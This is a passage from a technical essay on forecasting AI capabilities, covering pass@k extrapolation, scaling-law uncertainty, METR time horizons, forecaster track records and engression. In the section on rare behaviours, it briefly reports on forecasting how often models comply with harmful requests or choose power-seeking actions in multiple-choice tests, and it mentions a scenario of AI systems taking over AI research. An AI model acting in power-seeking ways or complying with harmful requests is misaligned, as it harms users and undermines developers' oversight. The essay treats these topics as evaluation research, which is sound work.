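A follow-up by an overlapping team supported the general approach but found faults in the first version. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared forecasts from small samples with results from 10,000 attempts per problem, on mathematics, programming and harmful prompts. Least squares did particularly badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. They give several reasons:

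- The values of pass@k at different k come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated.
- The variance of the estimates changes with k, but least squares treats it as constant.
- The power law may hold only at large k. If the unsolved share is A/k^α + B/k^β, with A much larger than B and α larger than β, a small sample reveals the first term but the second determines the eventual decline.

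The original distributional estimator did better than least squares but consistently underestimated success at large k. It sorted success rates into bins, which gave too much weight to the hardest problems. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta-binomial distribution directly to the counts, with p following a beta distribution across problems. Problems with no successes then need no special treatment.

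They also changed how to allocate attempts. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties broken by the fewest attempts. This avoids wasting attempts on distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 75% one, a difference that has no practical effect after 1,000 tries.

The table shows results for artificial data with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total. The errors are root-mean-square errors in the forecast success rate after 1,000 attempts per problem.

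| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original distributional estimator | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

This test favours the beta-binomial because the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an even spread is a beta distribution. On the real data, the complete new method came closest to the measured results across models and tests, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of the new sampling rule from the benefit of the new fit on those data.

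### How many attempts per problem?

A good fit to the observed counts does not guarantee a good forecast. With one attempt per problem, the two tests in the earlier example would be indistinguishable however many problems they contained, because both would have a 10% success rate. Two attempts per problem would distinguish them, because the second test would have many more problems with two successes. But two attempts would not distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance and different tails.

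Singh and Singh (2026) prove the general result in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n attempts per problem, the pooled counts determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. These averages give the unsolved share after up to n attempts, but beyond n they generally leave a range of possible values, even if more problems are added. The counts do not determine the exponent b either. Singh and Singh construct a distribution that produces exactly the same counts at 64 attempts as an even spread of p, but whose unsolved share eventually falls exponentially instead of as 1/(k + 1).

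They calculated the size of this range for Llama 3 models, using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. The table gives the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. It then gives the values that share could have if we knew only the results of 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems.

| Model and test | Based on 10,000 attempts | Possible range, 16 attempts | Possible range, 64 attempts |
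|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 70B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| 70B, CodeContests (programming) | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible value for the 70B model on MATH is more than 2,600 times the lowest, but with 64 attempts, all four ranges are narrow. These ranges leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of problems, which can be large. For the 8B model on MATH, a cautious 95% interval based only on the share of problems with no success in 16 attempts runs from almost zero to 42%.

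Singh and Singh also tested the beta-binomial forecast with 64 attempts per problem. On MATH, it overstated the unsolved share by about a third for the 8B model and by 43% for the 70B model. On CodeContests, it overstated the share by 6%. On GSM8K, it predicted an unsolved share of 0.001%, at least 85 times too low. The model had solved one of the 127 GSM8K problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, but its success rate on every other problem was above 20%. That problem has a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts and accounts for almost all the expected failures. A smooth beta distribution fitted mainly to easy problems assigned almost no probability to such a low success rate.

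As with GAMLSS models, the forecast is only as good as the assumed distribution. Singh and Singh recommend reporting such forecasts alongside the range that the data allow without assuming a distribution, and checking them against a larger number of attempts.

### Why the result does not extend to training compute

Making more attempts doesn't change any problem's p, so a forecaster who knows the distribution of p can use the formula to calculate the share of problems left unsolved after k attempts. More training changes p by different amounts on different problems, and no comparable formula gives the size of those changes. The success of distributional fits for repeated attempts is therefore only indirect evidence about forecasts for larger models.

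The fitted exponents do change with model size. In the results from Schaeffer and colleagues, b rises from 0.19 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.37 for the one with 12 billion parameters, so the larger model also gains more from each additional attempt. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar effect in a simple linear model, where the share of inputs with a success probability below a small value s is approximately

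P(p ≤ s) ≈ A·s^β + B·s^γ

As training reduces the model's error on new data, γ rises but β stays fixed. The term with the smaller exponent dominates near zero, so training thins the hard tail only until γ exceeds β. A forecaster applying this to language models would still have to fit another scaling curve to estimate how γ changes with compute.

The formula for R(k) also assumes that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures, such as repairing code after reading an error message. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) examines whether success in short attempts also predicts the results of one longer chain of reasoning. AI agents that work on a task for hours can correct their mistakes, so a forecast based on independent attempts could understate what they can do.

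### Rare behaviours across many queries

A developer who wants to know whether a model will ever behave dangerously has to consider the opposite end of the distribution, which contains the few queries with the highest probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries may include none of them, but a widely used model can receive billions of queries a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the small test. They convert each probability to a score:

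ψ = −log(−log p)

They then assume that, in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = c − dψ

They estimate c and d by least squares from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the left side to −log n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, ψₙ = (c + log n)/d. Converting this score back to pₙ shows that −log pₙ is proportional to n^(−1/d), so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log pₙ by the same factor.

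For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 2.67 at one query in 10,000, or a p of about one in 460, and then 1.78 at one in 100,000, or a p of about one in 60. A dangerous query can therefore be likely to appear at large scale even when the worst query in the test almost never succeeds.

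Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and tested them against results from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so its estimate of the tail depended mainly on typical queries. The first comparison below covers requests for harmful information.

| Forecast of the highest p | Extreme-value method | Normal fit to all scores |
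|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method erred more often on the cautious side. Its advantage was larger when forecasting the share of queries with p above a fixed threshold, with an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. In multiple-choice tests of whether models would choose power-seeking or similar actions, its average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

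These results support modelling the tail separately when the centre of the distribution predicts it poorly. They do not test every alternative, and a heavier-tailed distribution fitted to all the scores might have done better than the normal distribution. Each forecast also relies on ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test.

The forecasts require deployment queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues met this condition by drawing both from the same generated set. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers can adapt their queries after seeing what fails, so a forecast could be too low even if the extrapolation were perfect. A developer could reduce this problem by sampling test queries from past use or a small trial release.

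The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to deployments too large to test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. In their separate experiment on choosing which model to use to generate test queries, the method slightly overestimated the highest probability, and the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

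## Uncertainty about the scaling curve itself

A forecast for a larger model depends on a curve that nobody knows exactly. Let θ stand for the constants of the curve, such as its exponent and floor, and Y for the outcome at a given scale. The variance of the forecast has two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term is the average scatter around a plausible curve, and the second is the variance of the central prediction across plausible curves. Quantile regression and GAMLSS models mainly improve the estimate of the first term.

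Suppose scores on the log-odds scale are normally distributed around the true curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that the forecaster's uncertainty about the curve is normal, centered on their best curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard deviation of the forecast is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A threshold 1.0 above the best curve is 2 standard deviations away, so the chance of exceeding it is 2.3%. A forecaster who estimated the scatter perfectly but treated the curve as known would give a chance of 0.04%, about 50 times too low.

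An error in the curve also shifts the forecasts for every model in the same direction. The same forecaster would put the 0.98 quantile 0.62 above the best curve. The table gives the share of new models that would exceed that quantile.

| Position of the true curve | Share of models above the stated 0.98 quantile |
|---|---|
| 0.4 below the best curve | 0.04% |
| On the best curve | 2% |
| 0.4 above the best curve | 24% |

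Averaged over all the plausible curves, the share is 11%. Testing more models at the new scale would not bring the observed share closer to 11%, because all the models follow the same true curve.

### Small errors over long distances

If the loss floor is known, the excess loss (the part above the floor) follows a straight line on logarithmic scales. For n runs at log-compute xᵢ, with mean x̄ and residual standard deviation s, the variance of a least-squares line at log-compute x is

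s² · [1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The second part grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. Zhao and Ren point out that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to uncertainty about the exponent.

An error of Δα in the exponent multiplies the forecast excess loss by k^Δα when compute grows by a factor of k. An error of 0.005 over a 300-fold extrapolation therefore changes the excess loss by about 2.9% (300^0.005 ≈ 1.029). If the excess is 0.5 in a total loss of 2.2, that change is about 0.66% of the total. Agrusa and colleagues found training-loss gaps of at most 0.06% between repeated runs of their 30-billion-parameter model, about one-eleventh of that change. If both figures were standard deviations, run-to-run noise would make up less than 1% of the total variance. An exponent error of 0.005 is modest, given that the exponent for data moved from 0.28 to 0.37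 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla equation.

The floor and the exponent can also compensate for each other. Let k be compute relative to the largest run, and compare two invented curves:

L₁ = 1.7 + 0.5k^(−0.15)

L₂ = 1.8 + 0.4k^(−0.1875)

Both curves have a loss of 2.2 and the same slope at k = 1, and they differ by only 0.4% at a tenth of that compute. At k = 300 they predict 1.91 and 1.94, a difference of 1.3%. But the curves are so flat there that reaching 1.91 takes 2.9 times as much compute on the second curve as on the first. A small difference in predicted loss can therefore mean a large difference in the compute needed to reach a target.

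### Curves that fit equally well

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this disagreement on four published sets of scaling runs: Chinchilla, Llama 3, a set from Apple, and Delphi, an open suite of models from the Marin Project. Each set has 81 to 149 runs. They first fitted the standard five-constant equation from 3,125 starting points and kept the best result, a procedure close to the original Chinchilla one.

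They then searched for other values of the constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. From these, they took the curves that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the set with the narrowest range and 146 in the set with the widest.

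Part of this range comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had an average penalty between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so some alternatives fitted noticeably better than the standard curve. Starting the search from more points usually narrowed the range. But the search for the extreme curves could have missed some, so the true ranges may be wider.

Better optimisation does not always remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial losses with 2% noise and fitted a simpler curve with three constants, L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is compute. Two curves with penalties within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute at 300 times the largest run.

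### A certified envelope

To find the full range of predictions from near-best curves, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that comes with a proof. They first rewrite the three-constant curve as

L = E + B·r^s, with r = e^(−α) and s = ln(C/C_min)

C_min is the compute of the smallest run, and B is the excess loss there. Since s is never negative in the data, raising E, B or r can never lower a prediction. For any box of possible values, one corner therefore gives the lowest prediction for every run and the opposite corner gives the highest. The search for the upper limit works as follows:

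1. For each run, calculate the range of losses that the curves in a box can predict.
2. If the observed loss is outside this range, every curve in the box misses it by at least the gap. Averaging the penalties for these gaps gives a lower bound on the penalty of any curve in the box.
3. Discard the box if this bound is too far above the lowest possible penalty. Otherwise, split the box in two.
4. Continue with the box that allows the highest prediction at the target scale. Stop when every curve in that box fits well enough.

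The same search in the opposite direction gives the lower limit. In the artificial example, with a tolerance of 1%, the envelope at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs ran from 0.120 to 0.239, and each limit took less than a minute to certify. The same calculation for the five-constant equation took too much computation at the tolerances required, so the ranges for the four real sets are not certified.

The proof covers only curves of the assumed form. The artificial data came from a power law with no floor, whose exponent changes partway through from 0.47 to 0.33. At 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, that law gives a loss of about 0.045, less than half the lower limit of the envelope, so every curve in the envelope would understate the model's performance. The fitted equation can match the change in slope only as an approach to a floor, so it predicts too little further improvement.

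The envelope also gives only the range of curves that meet the tolerance, without assigning them probabilities, and a tolerance of 1% is not a confidence level. With ten runs and Laplace-distributed residuals, a curve whose average error is 1% larger than the best-fitting curve's makes the data only about 10% less likely. A conventional 95% interval for one quantity would include curves with average errors up to 21% larger. With 133 runs, that cutoff would be about 1.5%.

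A forecaster therefore can't calculate the second variance term from an envelope alone. For the range from 0.120 to 0.239, the standard deviation of the central prediction could be anywhere from almost zero, when one curve has nearly all the probability, to 0.06, when each extreme has half.

### Poorly tuned small models

A curve can also be wrong because the small runs behind it were not tuned well enough. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. They varied how many training configurations, such as different learning rates, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 configurations, they could not recover a usable scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

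Small models need more tuning because good configurations are rarer. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance that none comes this close is 72% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one.

If researchers do equally little tuning at every model size, the smallest models will tend to fall furthest short of their potential. The fitted curve will then be too steep and its forecasts too optimistic. Fitting the same runs more carefully cannot correct this bias, which would not be visible in the residuals or an envelope.

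### Putting probabilities on the curves

Bayesian methods give each possible curve a probability and average over them:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

The forecaster starts with a prior distribution for the constants and updates it with the observed runs. They then repeatedly draw a set of constants from the updated distribution and simulate an outcome around the resulting curve. The spread of these outcomes includes both the variance from uncertainty about the constants and the variance around the curve, to the extent that the model describes them correctly.

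A Gaussian process can represent uncertainty about a curve without fixing the curve's equation in advance. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) applies one to the training curves of 30 small language models spanning five widths and six depths. The process has a mean curve shared by all the models, deviations for individual models, and normal noise with constant variance.

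They withheld some of the models, predicted their entire training curves from those of the others, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. They repeated this ten times for each choice of withheld models. The reference slope, fitted to the full set of real curves, was −0.056.

| Training cost, as a share of the full set | Average slope | Spread across ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
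| 21% | −0.043 | 0.002 |
| 34% | −0.052 | 0.005 |
| 85% | −0.059 | 0.006 |

The choice that used the least compute had the smallest spread and the largest error, and that error was 6.5 times the spread. Over a 300-fold increase in compute, a slope error of 0.013 changes the predicted loss by about 8%. The ten repeats used the same training curves, so their spread mostly measures how unstable the fitting procedure is. Someone who used that spread as the second variance term would be far too confident.

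In one test, this method's central predictions were more accurate than those of a rival Gaussian process, but its predicted distributions were worse. Its average error was 0.11, against 0.26 for the rival, while its logarithmic score was 1.82, against 0.34, where lower is better. Its score also varied widely between repeats, which suggests that some of its predicted distributions were much too narrow. Still, using the predictions to choose each new model to train, by picking where they were most uncertain, produced more consistent scaling laws than choosing at random.

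### A Bayesian index of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

μ = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* is the slope for that benchmark. Actual scores follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), so σ is the scatter when the expected score is 50%. This is a beta regression with a constant precision for each benchmark. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to a precision of 24.

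Epoch AI, a research group, estimates all these quantities together. A forecast of a new score would need to include both the scatter of scores, which the beta distribution describes, and the uncertainty about the curve, which comes from C, D and *a*. The published 90% intervals cover only capability. They are also relative to two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose capabilities are fixed at 130 and 150 and so have no uncertainty.

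The index does not use compute or release dates, so a forecaster still has to choose a trend. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best reasoning models have gained 14 points per year, compared with 6 for other models. If the best model today is at 140, the best model in a year would be at 146 on the slower trend and 154 on the faster one. On the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the expected scores would be about 53% and 86%.

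By comparison, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. An interval of that width around 146 would give expected ARC-AGI scores between about 45% and 61%. The choice of trend matters more than uncertainty about any one model's capability.

### What a time horizon measures

Some of the best-documented AI forecasts concern time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long each of about 230 tasks, most of them in software, takes a human expert. For each AI model, it then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

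P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

The constant h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is a shorter task length on the same curve. With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

The 50% and 80% horizons are points on one model's success curve, not the median and 0.8 quantile of a distribution across models or developers. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The horizon is not the length of time a model can work by itself.

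A forecast of a future horizon has its own distribution, which describes the forecaster's uncertainty about where the best model's success curve will cross 50%.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, her median 24 and her 80th percentile 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

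Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, later calculated what different past trends would have implied.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The highest of these is 3.3 times the lowest, a wider range than the one between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles. Cotra started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster.

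Suppose a forecaster had given the three trends equal weight, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm of the horizon around each. The variance between trends would be 0.27 and the variance within them 0.09, so the choice of trend would account for three-quarters of the total variance.

Averaging over curves helps only if at least one of them is close to the truth. By March, Cotra was guessing that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The equal-weight mixture gives this a chance of less than 1%, and so does a log-normal distribution fitted to Cotra's January percentiles.

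Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, prompted the change. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon then kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach about 100 hours by the end of December.

The interval is wide because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Only 19 tasks took people more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. The lower end of the interval is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5 on the updated set of tasks, and the upper end is well above Cotra's 80th percentile, so the measurement alone could not show where the true horizon fell in the January forecast. Cotra gave more weight to the hard tasks that the model had solved,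 and to large software projects that AI agents had completed elsewhere.

In November, METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

### Uncertainty in the measurements

Errors in the human task times affect the level of the horizons more than their growth rate. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally does not affect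 their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

Modelling choices matter too. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that capping task length at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%.

The trend also depends on the assumed link between human time and difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight line in log time with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The revised estimates did better on proper scoring rules in cross-validation. Some of the growth in time horizons as models passed through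 the flat region may therefore reflect the measurement scale, so the growth rate from that period should be extrapolated with caution.

### Errors in one direction

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

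| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
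| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

All six outcomes were higher or earlier than forecast, which suggests an error in these forecasters' trend more than in their spread. If the trend had been right and the spread too narrow, the outcomes would have fallen on both sides of the forecasts. If the outcomes were independent and each forecast was a correct median, the chance of all six falling on the same side would be about 3%. A longer upper tail would not explain the pattern, since half of all outcomes exceed the median whatever the shape of the distribution.

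Todd gives a similar explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the earlier, slower trend and the faster one. Progress then continued at the faster rate.

The outcomes are far from independent, though, because most of them depend on the same general progress in AI. Suppose ten outcomes all exceed a forecaster's 0.8 quantiles. The chance of this would be one in ten million if the outcomes were independent, but 20% if they always moved together, in which case the forecaster might be perfectly calibrated. A one-sided record from a single period shows which way the trend was wrong, but it is weak evidence that the forecaster gave the faster trend too little probability.

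Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and not all of them were too low. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasters who started from a faster trend made the opposite error. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it described. A preliminary update in July put the figure at about 75%. The scenario was meant to show a most likely path rather than a median, so some shortfall would not be surprising. Still, two groups that started from different trends made mostly one-sided errors in opposite directions, which is what we would expect if the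 trend were the main source of error.

There is also a dispute about whether the benchmark trend is the right one to forecast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolated 80% horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for real work inside the companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could predict METR's next measurement accurately and still be wrong by that much about how long a task AI can reliably complete at work.

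## Forecasting beyond the compute and the period observed

The largest new models are usually trained with more compute than any model in the fitting data, and they always come later. A forecast for the next generation therefore has to go beyond both the range of compute and the period observed. Zhang and colleagues tested their capability boundary only where earlier and later models overlapped in compute.

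### Quantiles outside the range of the data

Quantile regression picks the curve with the lowest pinball loss on the observed models. Two curves that agree at every observed level of compute have the same loss, even if they are far apart outside that range. The extrapolation therefore depends on the assumed form of the curve, as it does in a fit to the mean.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023) illustrate this in *Engression* with data from a cubic curve. Outside the range of the data, a linear quantile regression continued in a straight line, a quantile forest (an average of many decision trees) stayed constant, and a neural network gave arbitrary predictions. They also calculate how far apart two curves can be at a distance δ beyond that range if they agree everywhere within it.

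| Curves allowed | Largest possible disagreement |
|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0 |
| Rising curves with a slope of at most L | Lδ |
| Any rising curve | Unlimited |

Suppose the 0.98 quantile of a benchmark score is 60% at the largest observed compute, and the forecaster assumes only that it rises by 0 to 25 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At ten times the compute, the quantile could be from 60% to 85%. Testing more models within the observed range would not narrow this interval. Fitting a sigmoid gives a single forecast, but only because the forecaster has assumed that shape. Other sigmoids may fit the observed scores almost as well and diverge at higher compute.

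*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) distinguishes extrapolation to new inputs from extrapolation to outcomes rarer than any in the data. For rare outcomes, a standard method starts from a quantile τ₀ that the data can support and extends it to a higher quantile τ:

q(τ) = q(τ₀) + σ · [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ − 1]/γ

Here σ is the scale of the tail and γ its shape. If the 0.9 quantile is 60%, σ is 4 points and γ is −0.2, the 0.999 quantile is 72%. But all three values can change with compute, so a forecast of the 0.999 quantile for a larger model requires both kinds of extrapolation.

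### Noise before the curve

The best case for using distributions to extrapolate comes from Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression. It relies on an assumption about where the noise enters. The usual regression model adds noise after the curve:

Y = g(X) + η

The alternative adds it to the input, before the curve:

Y = g(X + η)

In the first model, noise moves each outcome up or down. As Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, point out, the outcomes at a given x then contain information about the curve only at that x. In the second model, noise moves each outcome sideways along the curve. If g is increasing, the τ quantile of the outcomes at x is

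q_τ(x) = g(x + Q_τ(η))

where Q_τ(η) is the τ quantile of the noise. The high outcomes at the edge of the data are therefore values of g beyond the edge. To use them, a forecaster needs to know how far each one has moved, which depends on the distribution of η. The data further inside can reveal that distribution, because g is already known on both sides of them.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that this works under the following conditions:

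- The noise is independent of X and symmetric, and lies between −η_max and η_max.
- The data cover all values of X up to x_max.
- The curve is strictly monotone, twice differentiable and nonlinear.
- The true model has the assumed form, with noise before the curve. A term proportional to X is also allowed.

With unlimited data and noise added to the input of g, engression then recovers g exactly up to x_max + η_max, so more noise extends the range. If the noise is unbounded, the theorem sets no limit on this range, although a finite sample always does. If the noise is added to the output of g instead, the same assumptions about g do not determine its values beyond x_max at all.

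The guarantee is weakest for high quantiles. Engression recovers the τ quantile of Y only up to

x_max + η_max − Q_τ(η)

because the high quantiles at x depend on values of g further to the right. If η is uniform, the median is recoverable to a distance of η_max beyond the data, the 0.9 quantile to 0.2 η_max and the 0.98 quantile to only 0.04 η_max. The theorem therefore helps much more with forecasts of the typical outcome than with forecasts of the upper tail.

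Engression fits a neural network g(x, ε) that turns random numbers ε into simulated outcomes. It minimises

E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. For a single outcome variable, this is the CRPS. The first term favours simulated outcomes close to the real ones, and would lead to the median if used alone. The second stops the simulated outcomes from collapsing to a single value. Fitting one quantile at a time does not give the same benefit, even if the noise does come before the curve, because a single quantile does not reveal the distribution of η.

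### Tests of engression

Shen and Meinshausen simulated data from four curves, with inputs up to 2 and normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1. They compared engression with neural networks of the same design that predicted only the mean or median. All methods were accurate within the range of the data. Beyond that range, the ordinary networks' predictions varied widely across 20 repeats. Engression's estimate of the median stayed close to the truth up to about 4, then began to drift. That is roughly the range the theorem predicts, since about 97.5% of the noise was below 2.

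They also used real data from fields such as climate science and public health, in 59 prediction tasks with one input each. For each task, they split the data at a cutoff in the input, trained on one side and tested on the other, for a total of 590 tests. They chose the neural networks' settings by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method on the same test.

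| Method | More than 10% above the best | More than 30% above | More than double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Neural network, median | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Neural network, mean | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear quantile regression | 61% | 38% | 13% |
| Quantile forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

Engression was the most reliable method, but these results do not show that noise usually comes before the curve. Most pairs of variables were used in both directions, with each variable predicted from the other, and noise can't come before the curve in both directions unless the relationship is linear. Engression may have done well partly because its predictions remain reasonable when noise comes after the curve. Shen and Meinshausen prove that its fit approaches a straight line in a simple quadratic example of this kind, and linear methods also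 did fairly well on the real data.

Buriticá and Engelke found that engression did about as well as their own method on simulated data with noise added to the curve's output. Their method rescales both variables and assumes a nearly linear relationship at the edge of the data. Engression seemed to underestimate the slope of a cubic curve, as expected of a fit that tends towards a straight line.

There is much less evidence on tails. The 590 tests scored central predictions, and Shen and Meinshausen show 95% prediction intervals for only three datasets. On those datasets, engression kept good coverage outside the training range, while linear quantile regression, quantile forests and ordinary linear regression did not. The intervals did not account for the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample.

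Theory for realistic sample sizes is also at an early stage. In the quadratic case, the proven bound on the error of a quantile shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (2026) describes finite-sample analysis of the neural-network version as limited. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses the same noise structure to extrapolate how several inputs act together.

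### Efficiency as noise in log-compute

Shen and Meinshausen did not study AI models, so applying their result to scaling laws is an inference. The case for it is that developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute. A more efficient training method has much the same effect as extra compute, shifting a model along the compute axis of the scaling curve.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto measured these differences using 77 models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Models in a family, such as Llama 2, share a training recipe but differ in size. The researchers combined standard benchmark scores into three measures of capability. Within each family with known compute, the main measure rose almost linearly with log-compute. This let them express any model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model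 would need to match it.

They tested the approach by fitting curves to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that earlier work had called emergent. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on the stronger models.

| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from capability on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
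| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Much of the error in forecasts from compute seems to come from differences in efficiency that also affect other benchmarks. The fitted curves that Ruan and colleagues published in May 2024 also gave good predictions for models released over the next four months. But the method needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks. Before the model is trained, its efficiency is unknown, so a forecaster has to treat it as a random draw.

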